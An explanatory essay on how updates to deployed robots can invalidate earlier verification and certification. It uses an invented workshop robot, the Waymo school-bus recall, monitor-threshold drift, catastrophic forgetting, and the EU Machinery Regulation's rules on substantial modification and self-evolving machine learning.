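# Updating what deployed robots know: keeping verification valid and showing people the robot's current state

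## What a deployed robot knows and how that changes after delivery

A deployed robot has left its maker and works in a factory, hospital or home, or on the road. Its software rarely stays as it was at delivery. New maps arrive, the list of objects it can handle grows, engineers retrain its neural networks, and some robots adjust themselves as they work. An *update* here means any change after deployment to the robot's data, parameters, software or rules. Updates matter for safety because people tested and approved the robot before it changed. They also matter to the people who work beside the robot and are used to how it behaves.

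Saying that a robot "knows" something means only that it holds information that affects what it does. A *representation* is any internal form in which the robot holds that information.

### The workshop robot

An invented example is a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-finger gripper that fetches parts in a workshop. When a mechanic asks for a bearing, the robot drives to the right shelf, picks the bearing out of its bin and brings it to the bench. The knowledge it needs for this is stored in five places.

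The map records walls, shelves, the charging dock and the lanes where the robot may drive. The object list has a line for every part, with its number, bin, weight and how hard to grip it. The task rules are short statements that engineers wrote, such as "drive no faster than 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person". All three are *explicit knowledge*, which means a person can read them item by item and find, for example, that the bearings are listed in bin 14.

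The fourth and fifth places are neural networks. The perception network turns camera images into a list of the objects and people in view and where they are. The action policy uses that list and the mechanic's request to produce the motions of the arm and gripper. The knowledge here is a *learned representation*, held in the network's weights, which are numbers set during training, and in its activations, which are intermediate values the network computes afresh from each image. No single weight stands for "bearing", so an engineer can't simply look up what the network holds about bearings. She can show it pictures and see what it outputs, or use specialised tools.

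The two kinds are not fully separate, because networks often write the readable files. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learning robots work, describes a robot memory called ReMEmbR, in which a network captions what the camera sees and stores each caption with a place and a time. When asked for a soda machine, the robot drove to a water fountain, which the network had captioned as a "silver machine". Nobody had checked that entry, although anyone could have read it.

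### One approved version

Four terms describe how people come to accept such a machine as safe. *Verification* means showing by proof, test or analysis that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, engineers measure whether the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second near a person. *Validation* means confirming that the finished system does what people wanted where it will work, for instance that the mechanics get the right parts and nobody trips over the robot. *Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that the system meets set rules. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the workshop robot, the claim might be that it will not strike anyone in the lanes, and the evidence might be braking tests, measured rates of person detection, and an analysis showing that the speed rule overrides the action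 policy.

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 workshop paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes certification as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that a system legally counts as safe enough and that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe.

In traditional certification, engineers complete the requirements before the machine goes into operation, then design, build and test it, and an authority approves the single finished version. The result is a *fixed system*, one whose functions stay as they were at approval. The TAS Functionality Node, a research group at the University of Bristol, says people normally assume that a system's characteristics do not change much after it is made.

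Fisher and colleagues explain that current certification assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change over the life of the system. This is a fair description of a welding arm behind a fence, but it fits the workshop robot poorly. Even if the robot never receives an update, its conditions move away from those it was approved under. Mechanics move benches, suppliers change their packaging, and the robot ages. A sensor that should report twenty times a second may drop to ten, or keep reporting on time with readings that have drifted.

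### Why makers change it anyway

A deployed robot's knowledge most often needs updating because its surroundings change, and a robot that cannot revise its map soon starts failing at tasks. A survey by Gao and colleagues describes DynaMem, which keeps a three-dimensional map of objects and deletes entries that new depth images contradict. In changing surroundings, it completed 70% of its pick-and-drop tasks, compared with 30% for OK-Robot, an earlier system that used a static map. Learned representations can be just as brittle. In LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of robot policies covered in the same survey, changes to the camera cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8% when it had only an outside view of the scene. The test is harsh, but a workshop robot faces much the same problem if its camera bracket is knocked.

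Some defects appear only in use, and the same visible failure can have several causes that need different repairs. Gao and colleagues note that when a gripper closes on nothing, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the object's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp, or moved too late. The first might need a corrected entry, the second new weights in the action policy, and the third a faster computer or a change to the control software. If the maker chooses the wrong repair, it changes an approved robot without fixing the defect.

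New tasks are the third reason. A workshop that starts to stock glass sight tubes will add them to the robot's object list. That may not be enough, because the robot could recognise a tube without knowing how to grip it, a point the survey makes about cups. The robot would then also need a retrained policy.

### Kinds of update

We can classify most updates by what changes and by whether anyone outside the robot checks the change before the robot acts on it. In *release-based updating*, the robot stays fixed between versions, and the maker trains and checks each version before shipping it. In *learning in operation*, the robot changes its own parameters or knowledge while in use, without a new release.

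| What changes | Release-based updating | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| A data entry | The maker sends an object list with forty new parts | The robot finds the bearings in bin 22 and corrects its own list |
| Network weights | The maker retrains the perception network on pictures of new packaging | The robot adjusts its grasping weights after each dropped part |
| A whole module | The maker replaces the route planner | The robot adds "open a drawer" to its library of skills |
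| A rule | The maker lowers the speed limit near people | The robot keeps a mechanic's "castings go on the lower shelf" as a standing instruction |

The right-hand column covers only changes that last beyond the task and alter later behaviour, so the table leaves out ordinary sensing. A robot that sees someone step into the lane, brakes, and drives on has done what the testers approved it to do.

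What a robot picks up on the job can also become part of a later version. YAY Robot, another system in the survey by Gao and colleagues, follows spoken corrections such as "move left" immediately, and its developers later use those corrections to retrain the policy.

The amount of data changed is also a poor guide to how much a robot's behaviour will change. According to the survey, adjusting 1.4% of a policy's parameters worked as well as retraining the whole network on tasks with a Franka robot arm. One wrong digit in the object list's grip-force column is enough to make a robot crush a sight tube. Any of these changes can make earlier test results unreliable.

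### How robots learn after delivery now

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large pretrained models for robots, divides robot learning into four stages of the training procedure: pre-training, offline fine-tuning, online adaptation and continuous learning. For someone who has to vouch for a robot, it is more useful to know where the new knowledge is stored. Gao and colleagues say it can be stored in memory outside the network, in separate modules, or in the shared weights that every task uses.

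*Learning While Deploying* (2026) argues that robots with shared weights can usefully pool their experience to improve one common policy, because a fleet meets many more tasks, objects and rare mishaps than a single robot does. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, sixteen two-armed robots sent records of their own attempts and of human corrections to a common store. A training process used these records to improve the policy, then sent the new version back to the robots. With four hours for each method, or about 60 robot-hours, this approach scored 0.95 across eight real tasks, compared with 0.76 for further training on example actions. The 0.95 includes credit for partial progress on half the tasks, so it is not a plain success rate. The comparison is also between whole workflows, so the gain cannot be attributed to any single component.

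A few months later, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) described a larger trial, in which 96 robots learned from their own failures without new expert demonstrations. For each failure, the method finds a matching segment of a successful attempt and trains the policy towards the actions recorded there. On a multi-stage phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. On robots that had contributed no training data, the final policies' success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% across all five tasks, with 120 trials per task. People still marked every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards.

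Fleet learning can be either a series of releases or learning in operation. If the maker tests each new policy before sending it to the robots, each update is a release, however frequent. If new weights go out as soon as the training computer produces them, the only real difference from a robot that retrains itself is where that computer is. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) firmly recommends releases in *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*. In their loop, engineers find a gap in the robot's abilities, collect data aimed at it, and update the model offline. They then check the model on new and old tasks together and against safety constraints, deploy it only if it meets thresholds set in advance, and keep the previous version available. The monograph doesn't report how many makers follow this advice.

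Other methods change a robot's behavior without changing its weights. *VLRLA* (2026) presents a robot policy whose input includes a running history of its own attempts and rewards, so earlier episodes can affect what it does next. Comparing network files is therefore not enough to track versions, since two workshop robots with identical networks could still reach for a part differently because their histories differ. Gao and colleagues suggest finding where a change is stored by clearing the context, removing the stored records or restoring the old weights, and checking which of these makes the improvement disappear.

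A robot's memory can also become outdated when its weights change. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot whose planning program calls on a learned policy and keeps written advice about when to do so. Suppose the advice is to avoid the policy for grasping because it used to fail. After an update the policy may grasp well, but a planner that follows the old advice won't use it for grasping, so the improvement will go undetected. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified for the policy now in use, both when the robot adopts a new policy and when it returns to the old one. The same problem could occur in the workshop robot if its object list contains the line "ask a mechanic to pick this one".

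Fully on-board learning also exists, at least in research. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, 2026) splits the robot's model into a part that stays frozen once it leaves the laboratory and a part that keeps growing on the robot. The growing part stores cases that lie slightly outside what the robot was trained on and that have passed the system's own check. Singh reports that this raised the success rate of the robot's actions by 13.9 percentage points. The robot performs the check, and no engineer at the manufacturer sees the result before a case is added.

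Robots usually learn within a frame that their designers chose, with set inputs, output categories and routines. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (Su, 2026) proposes that this frame should change as well. A robot that tells objects apart by shape and weight might discover that colour works better in a certain room, or that a washing machine's quick cycle needs only a short fixed sequence of button presses. In Su's experiments, the average routine shrank from 13 actions to 4. New categories are difficult for testers because nobody can measure before delivery how well a robot will recognise a class of object that it creates afterwards.

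### Evolving functionality

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *evolving functionality* for these robots' "ability to adapt and change in function over time". The paper, a research roadmap from a British workshop on autonomous systems, argues that existing standards do not accommodate such machines.

The first is about requirements. Most conventional methods assume that engineers can specify these completely and precisely before the system goes into operation, and that they stay valid afterwards. The second is about order. Industry standards, explicitly or implicitly, follow a sequence from requirements through design and implementation to testing before deployment. A system that adapts in use follows a loop instead, and the standard sequence has no stage for renewing the evidence. None of the aircraft and drone standards that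 the paper reviews, including DO-178C for airborne software, covers the learning-based systems then under development for drones. According to the paper, this gap keeps promising machines out of service, and standards should extend beyond design time and allow "continuous certification at runtime".

Their list dates from 2022 and comes from aviation, so for a workshop robot we have to rely on the general argument. That argument is much stronger against learning in operation than against releases. A maker who ships one new version a year can repeat the whole process each time, at some expense. One who ships every week probably cannot, and will want to know which steps are safe to skip. A robot that rewrites its own object list during use has no finished version to submit to an authority.

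Abeywickrama and colleagues note that specifications can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to learning, because what people want from the system, its surroundings, or their trust in it changes. If the workshop begins to take in school groups on Fridays, a speed limit that engineers chose with trained mechanics in mind may be wrong, even though the robot's software and data have not changed.

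## Why a change in one representation can void earlier evidence

A verification result shows that a particular system meets a particular requirement under particular conditions. For example, engineers might find that version 12 of the workshop robot, on a dry floor in normal lighting, slows to 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person. Their test did not cover version 13, a wet floor, or a limit of 0.2 metres per second. When the Friday school groups change the requirement, or a retrained network changes the system, the old result may no longer support the claim that people now want to make.

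### What a verification result covers

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe the conditions in such a result with a term from the car industry. A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of circumstances its designers intended it for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. They would like a similar definition for robots in homes and elsewhere, though a living room varies in less orderly ways than a road.

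The table shows which of the three each update to the workshop robot alters.

| Update | System | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker corrects a bin number | Changed | Same | Same |
| The maker retrains the perception network | Changed | Same | Same |
| A new map adds a second room | Changed | Changed, because the robot now drives there | Same |
| The maker lowers the speed limit near people to 0.2 metres per second | Changed, because the rule is in the software | Same | Changed |
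| The owner stops using the robot at night | Same | Narrower | Same |

Data count as part of the system, so correcting a bin number produces a different system even if the code stays the same. One update can also change both the system and the conditions it operates in. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's stopgap was to tighten the weather limits on its service, which changed the conditions, and to update the cars' maps, which changed the system. Waymo also changed the conditions without fixing the fault when it stopped driving on freeways after some cars had entered closed construction zones. NHTSA lists this as an interim measure until new software is ready.

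Some changes cannot invalidate an earlier result. If engineers have proved that the robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second near a person anywhere in the workshop, then it never does so in the north aisle, and it never exceeds 0.5 metres per second near a person either. A claim that something never happens still holds under narrower conditions or a weaker requirement, but an average may not hold under narrower conditions. Suppose the perception network misses 1% of people in a test where nine scenes in ten are daytime scenes. It could be missing 5% at night and about 0.56% by day. An owner who then ran the robot only at night would get a miss rate five times what the testers reported.

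This kind of shortcut doesn't work when the system itself changes, because new weights are not a narrower or weaker version of the old ones. Someone has to show that the change cannot affect whether the system meets the requirement, or check the requirement again.

A mathematical proof can also stop applying to a robot after an update. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers often cannot prove anything about a complex system directly, so they build a simplified model of it and prove the requirement for the model. If the updated robot no longer matches the model, the proof is still correct for the model but may not hold for the robot. For example, the model may assume that the perception network reports a person within 0.2 seconds, while the retrained network takes 0.35. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would then travel another 22 centimetres before it starts to brake. Rechecking the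 proof would not reveal this problem, because its steps are still correct.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, NHTSA, that December, is the best public record of an update undoing a behaviour that had been sound. American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

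Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released new driverless software, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that was properly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, past the school bus's flashing lights.

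Waymo traces the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The company's field monitoring detected it. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Neither Waymo's account nor NHTSA's identifies the two events as the same one. NHTSA also thought it very likely that there had been other incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

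In October Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the matter again, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The filing, dated 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations from 25 September to 14 November. Waymo reports no collisions. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already installed the software, so "recall" here means a formal record of the defect and its remedy.

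Waymo changed the software so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The remedy it describes therefore corrects the decision, although a change to the prediction set off the trouble. This suggests that the wrong order of priorities existed before August but did no harm, because the old predictions rarely or never brought the two aims into conflict beside a stopped bus. If so, a tester could have watched the old version wait correctly at a thousand buses without learning which aim took priority. Her results would have been valid only for the feature combined with the old predictions.

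### After the fix

School officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents by late November. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, they said five of these came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which told them that software updates were in place to fix the issue. Waymo's own filing says installation began that day, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software. The survey *Physical AI* points out that releasing a new policy does not by itself activate it on a robot, so anyone who counts failures "after the update" needs to know which machines were running it.

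That explanation only works up to 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and that the latest violation came two days before the district's statement of 14 January.

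In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was good enough, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026. It also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recalls should work for vehicle software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

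NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix appears in a query, not a finding, and is weaker evidence than it sounds. About two months passed between the broad deployment in September and the end of the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most of the incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if it halved the weekly rate. The total number of incidents would help, but NHTSA has marked it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a secondary account of the opening document. Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the first event in Waymo's chronology led to no ticket.

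Nobody has yet established why the later incidents happened. The fix may not have covered every situation in which the two aims conflict, or the cars may have passed buses for reasons unrelated to priority vehicles. In at least one case, on 12 January, a car drove on after a human remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt asking whether it faced a school bus with active signals, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board, which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, has not determined a probable cause. The query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

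The account of the original defect doesn't depend on what the query finds, because Waymo could be right about what went wrong in September and still have repaired it incompletely.

### An unchanged part with a changed input

The feature for priority vehicles failed even though, as far as the filing shows, nobody had changed it. The same can happen to any component that uses another component's output. Engineers test it on the inputs it receives at the time, but a later update to the component that produces those inputs can change them.

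Sometimes the meaning of a rule's input changes. Suppose the maker of the workshop robot retrains the perception network to distinguish more kinds of object, and the network now labels a mechanic pushing a trolley "trolley" instead of "person". The rule about driving slowly near a person is unchanged, so an inspector who reads it will find it correct. But the robot will now pass the mechanic at full speed, because the rule depends on the label "person", which now covers fewer people.

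In other cases the meaning stays roughly the same but the values shift, which is harder to notice. Suppose the workshop robot has a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the robot while it runs. The perception network gives every scene a hazard score, and the monitor stops the arm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Before delivery, engineers collected scores for thousands of real hazards and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores fell below it.

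Assume that the scores of hazards follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of hazards that the monitor misses is the area of the curve to the left of the threshold t:

miss rate = Φ((t − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the standard function for the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point. A miss rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations below the mean. The maker then retrains the network, and hazards now score half a standard deviation lower on average, with the same spread. The threshold has not moved, but it is now only 1.826 standard deviations below the mean:

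Φ(−2.326 + 0.5) = Φ(−1.826) ≈ 0.034

The monitor now misses about 3.4% of hazards, more than three times as many as before, even though its own code and settings have not changed since approval. A shift of a full standard deviation would raise the miss rate to about 9.2%.

This is dangerous because the new network can look good. Suppose harmless scenes have the same spread and also score half a standard deviation lower. The network then separates hazards from harmless scenes as well as before, so a test that only checks whether hazards score higher than harmless scenes will show no change. If the monitor used to stop the arm needlessly in 5% of harmless scenes, it will now do so in about 1.6%, and people in the workshop will reasonably conclude that the update was an improvement. A short test of the monitor could also miss the problem. With a hundred hazards, engineers would expect one miss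 from the old combination and three or four from the new one, but about one time in seven the new one would miss at most one.

Anyone who knows about the shift can easily restore the 1% miss rate by lowering the threshold by the same half standard deviation. But the original evidence was for the monitor used with one particular network, and the file may not have recorded that.

### Forgetting, and small changes with large effects

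Retraining can also unintentionally damage a network's existing abilities. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of what a network learned from earlier examples when engineers train it further on new ones. It happens because ordinary training reduces error only on the new examples, and learning the new task often requires changing weights that the old task relied on.

A toy network with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it sets the grip force, in newtons, from two features of a part, "shiny" and "round", each either 1 or 0. It multiplies each feature by its weight, initially 10, and adds the results. Bearings are shiny and round, so they get 10 + 10 = 20 newtons, which is correct. The workshop then starts stocking steel plates, which are shiny but not round and need 30 newtons. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much its feature contributed to the error. If the network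 trains only on plates, the "round" feature is always 0, so its weight stays at 10 while the "shiny" weight rises from 10 to 30. The plates now get the right force, but the bearings get 30 + 10 = 40 newtons, twice what they need.

The network could have handled both tasks, since weights of 30 and −10 give 30 newtons for plates and 20 for bearings. Training on plates alone didn't require those weights, whereas training on a mixture of plates and bearings would have led to them. Mixing old examples with new ones is the usual way to preserve earlier abilities, and it works if the maker has kept the old examples and knows which abilities matter. A robot that adjusts its own grasping weights after each dropped part is less protected because it learns only from the parts it has dropped recently.

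In a network with millions of weights, nobody can trace the damage by hand as we just did. The robot gives no error message when it loses an ability, and the loss may be confined to one kind of bearing in poor light. So good results on plates don't show that the new version can still handle bearings, even though there was good evidence that the old version could.

Light retraining can also be risky. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on what the robot does, just as a wrong digit in the object list's grip-force column can. There are several separate reasons why small weight changes can have large effects.

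Many of a robot's outputs are choices, so a tiny shift in a score can reverse an action. For example, a score of 0.501 may mean "go" and 0.499 "wait". Layers can also magnify a change. If each of fifty layers passes on a signal 1% stronger than before, the final signal is about 64% stronger, since 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64. Many modern networks rescale the signal between layers, which reduces this effect but does not rule it out. A robot's actions also change its surroundings and therefore what it observes next, as *Physical AI* explains. If the gripper arrives a few millimetres to the left, it may nudge the part, and the next image then shows a situation that was rare in training.

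Many weights can also differ without any change in what the network computes, as when engineers swap two units in a layer along with all their connections. A maker who wants to argue that an update is minor therefore has to base the argument on what the robot does.

### Is this any different from ordinary software?

An engineer from outside robotics might find this excessive and ask why robots should be a special case. Browsers and phones get new versions every few weeks, banks update the programs that move money, and nobody thinks each release invalidates everything known about the last one.

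Ordinary software updates also void evidence, which is why software teams rerun old tests on new versions. But they can often limit how much they rerun, because well-made programs consist of modules with specifications between them. For example, a module that sorts a list of numbers has a short and complete specification, which is to return the same numbers in ascending order. Suppose engineers have shown that a route planner works whenever it receives a correctly sorted list. If they replace the sorting method with a faster one, they only need to show that the new method also sorts correctly for the evidence about the planner's results to remain valid.

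Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. In a conventional system, engineers work out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the vehicle to meet that requirement. They can then replace a sensor with a new one that meets the same reliability target. Leahy and colleagues think this method will have to change for autonomous systems, whose software interprets sensor data and plans as it runs. Even a plain instruction like "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves perceiving, deciding and executing, and a requirement means something different at each stage. Engineers may be able to verify one stage, but combining the results for all the stages into a claim about the whole vehicle is much harder.

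A learned component usually lacks a specification that would confine the effects of a change to it. "Lists every person in view" would be ideal for a perception network, but no real network meets it, so evidence about the planner cannot rest on it. Engineers can easily specify the form of the output, such as a score between 0 and 1 where higher means more dangerous. Both networks in the threshold example meet that specification, so an automatic interface check would have accepted the new one. But the threshold depended on the exact values that one version produced, which no specification covered.

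Still, people who draw this contrast tend to overrate ordinary software, which is full of dependencies that nobody wrote down. If a specification requires only that bins be sorted by ascending distance, it doesn't settle which of two equally distant bins comes first. The old sorting method may always have put the north aisle first, and the new one may not, so the robot could start taking a different route past the mechanics even though the update meets the specification. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. If a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not the specification guarantees it.

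Waymo's recall is a poor example of a problem caused by machine learning. The filing refers to changes in the "method" of prediction without stating whether that method was a neural network. A hand-written rule that predicted a bus's intentions differently would have triggered the same feature. The system lacked a statement of which aim comes first when a car is waiting for a school bus, and programmers can leave that out of any kind of software.

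Specifications can be useful for learned parts too, but they must be statistical. The maker of the workshop robot could require that, with every new perception network, the existing threshold miss at most 1% of hazards on a fixed set of scenes. After each retraining, the maker could rescale the network's scores until they met this requirement. This test would have caught the shift of half a standard deviation before anyone installed the new network.

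An average like this is a looser constraint than the specification of a sorting module, because the same 1% can consist of different hazards. Suppose the robot detects people with both a camera network and a laser scanner, each of which misses 1% of them. If the misses are independent, both fail together for one person in 10,000, and the assurance case may depend on that number. The maker then retrains the camera network on images labelled automatically by the scanner. People the scanner missed are unlabelled in those images, so the network learns to ignore them too. The network can still miss exactly 1% of people and pass its specification, but in the worst case both now fail together for one person in 100.

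## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Somebody has to decide whether a retrained camera network like that one can go onto approved robots without a new approval. An authority that re-examined every change, even a corrected bin number, would have little time for other work. If it left every decision to the maker, it would depend on the maker to spot dangers that the maker's own test had missed. Regulators and researchers mostly favour one of three answers, though laws tend to mix them.

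### Three positions on approval

The strictest approach is to approve only frozen versions. Assessors examine version 12, the maker ships version 12, and any later version that could affect safety goes back to the assessors, because evidence about version 12 may not hold for its successors. Aviation authorities come closest to this view. The team at Shanghai AI Laboratory recommends something similar as engineering practice, though in their process the maker does the checking. The drawback is delay, which can itself be dangerous. Waymo began installing its school-bus correction six days after deciding on it. If an authority had needed three months to approve the new version, Waymo would have had to park its cars or keep driving them with the faulty software.

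Assessors can also approve a described range of changes in advance. The maker sets out in its original application which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. Later changes within that range need no new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. This saves assessors from repeating work, but a harmful change can still pass if the planned tests don't detect the problem. For example, a plan that accepted any retrained camera network that missed at most 1% of people would have accepted the one that had learned the laser scanner's blind spots.

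It is still mainly researchers who support letting a robot change continuously as long as it is checked continuously. Abeywickrama and colleagues want standards to allow certification to continue while the machine runs. Fisher and colleagues proposed an architecture in which the system renews its own certification as it and its surroundings change. They are right that freezing the software isn't enough, because the robot still drifts away from what was approved when mechanics move benches and sensors age. But the checker is hard to trust. A runtime monitor with a fixed threshold can start missing three times as many hazards when a retrained network changes its inputs, so somebody has to keep the evidence for the monitor up to date too. None of the regimes below accepts runtime checking as a substitute for assessing the product before it goes into use.

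### Substantial modification in EU machinery law

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will apply to most machinery sold in the European Union, including the workshop robot. Cars, aircraft and many household appliances have their own laws. The maker must show that its machine meets the health and safety requirements in Annex III, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. For most machines the maker does this alone, but for the categories in Annex I it may need a *notified body*, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products.

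A later change sends someone back through this procedure if it is a *substantial modification*. This means a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use, where:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- the change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk; and
- the machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

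Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for that machine and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

The definition works well for physical changes, such as bolting a longer arm onto a robot, but it fits software badly. Suppose the workshop's owner hires a consultant to retrain the person detector, and the new version misses more people. The maker did not plan this change, and it makes the robot more dangerous. But the obvious remedy is to restore the old network, which involves no guard or protective device and has nothing to do with stability, so on a literal reading the owner has made no substantial modification. The preamble to the adopted version of the same law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), is looser.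 Under that wording, a change is substantial when it requires "new significant protective measures". An authority might rely on the preamble, or argue that the robot now needs an extra scanner, which would be a protective device.

The threshold is lower for dealers. An importer or distributor legally becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that means its compliance "might be affected". The consultant's retraining could therefore have different legal consequences depending on whether the dealer or the owner ordered it.

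The condition about planning gives makers considerable discretion, since they normally plan their own updates. According to the preamble, the risk assessment should address the software updates that the maker foresees when the machine goes on sale, but the regulation doesn't specify in how much detail. A statement such as "We will improve the perception software from time to time" foresees updates in a loose sense but would be useless to an assessor. The definition also sets no deadline for planning the change.

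The experts writing the European Commission's guide to the regulation are also finding this hard. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded two meetings on substantial modification, with "slow progress".

Planned updates can still need outside approval if the maker holds a type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining the design and a specimen. The certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must tell the notified body about every modification to the approved type that may affect conformity, and each one needs an addition to the certificate. This is close to approving frozen versions, except that the maker decides which changes may affect conformity and so which ones to report.

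A maker who releases software every week may prefer another procedure, *full quality assurance*. The notified body approves the maker's whole system for designing, testing and inspecting its products, then audits it and can visit unannounced. The procedure requires the maker to report intended changes to that system, but not each change to the product, so it looks much better suited to frequent releases. However, an outsider may never examine a particular version before it reaches the workshop.

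### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

Under two entries in Annex I, notified bodies assess some products that use machine learning. One entry covers components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machinery with such systems built in. A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. Slowing down near people is a safety function of the workshop robot, and it depends on the perception network.

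Both entries are in Part A of the annex, so a notified body is compulsory. The legislators require one because, according to the preamble, these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. For machinery with a built-in system, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) recommends that the body assess only that system. This keeps the cost down. But Waymo's feature for priority vehicles failed because of a change elsewhere in the software, and an assessor who looked at only one of the two parts could easily have missed the problem. The law leaves such interactions to the maker's own risk assessment.

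The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term plainly covers a person detector that adjusts its own weights while in use, but people disagree about whether it covers one whose weights have stayed fixed since the maker trained it.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that under the regulation, a system's capability matters and not only when the learning happened, so a network trained before delivery to adapt its behaviour can qualify. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* explicitly includes systems whose parameters stay fixed after deployment. Intertek says only a few machine-learning models keep learning once in use, so the broad reading would cover far more products. Intertek has a commercial interest in that result because it sells testing, but its argument has some merit, since a frozen network is just as opaque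 as one that keeps learning and depends just as much on its training data.

The wording fits the narrow reading better. If every trained network were self-evolving, "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough, and the legislators would not have needed to add "self-evolving". The preamble also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network doesn't fit that second part, because nobody programmed line by line how the detector recognises a person.

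The practical effect depends on whether the detector is sold separately. If it is, the narrow reading takes it out of Part A of Annex I but probably leaves it in Part B, which lists protective devices that detect people. The supplier of a Part B device can skip the notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records concerns raised in April that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements, so the supplier may well need a notified body anyway.

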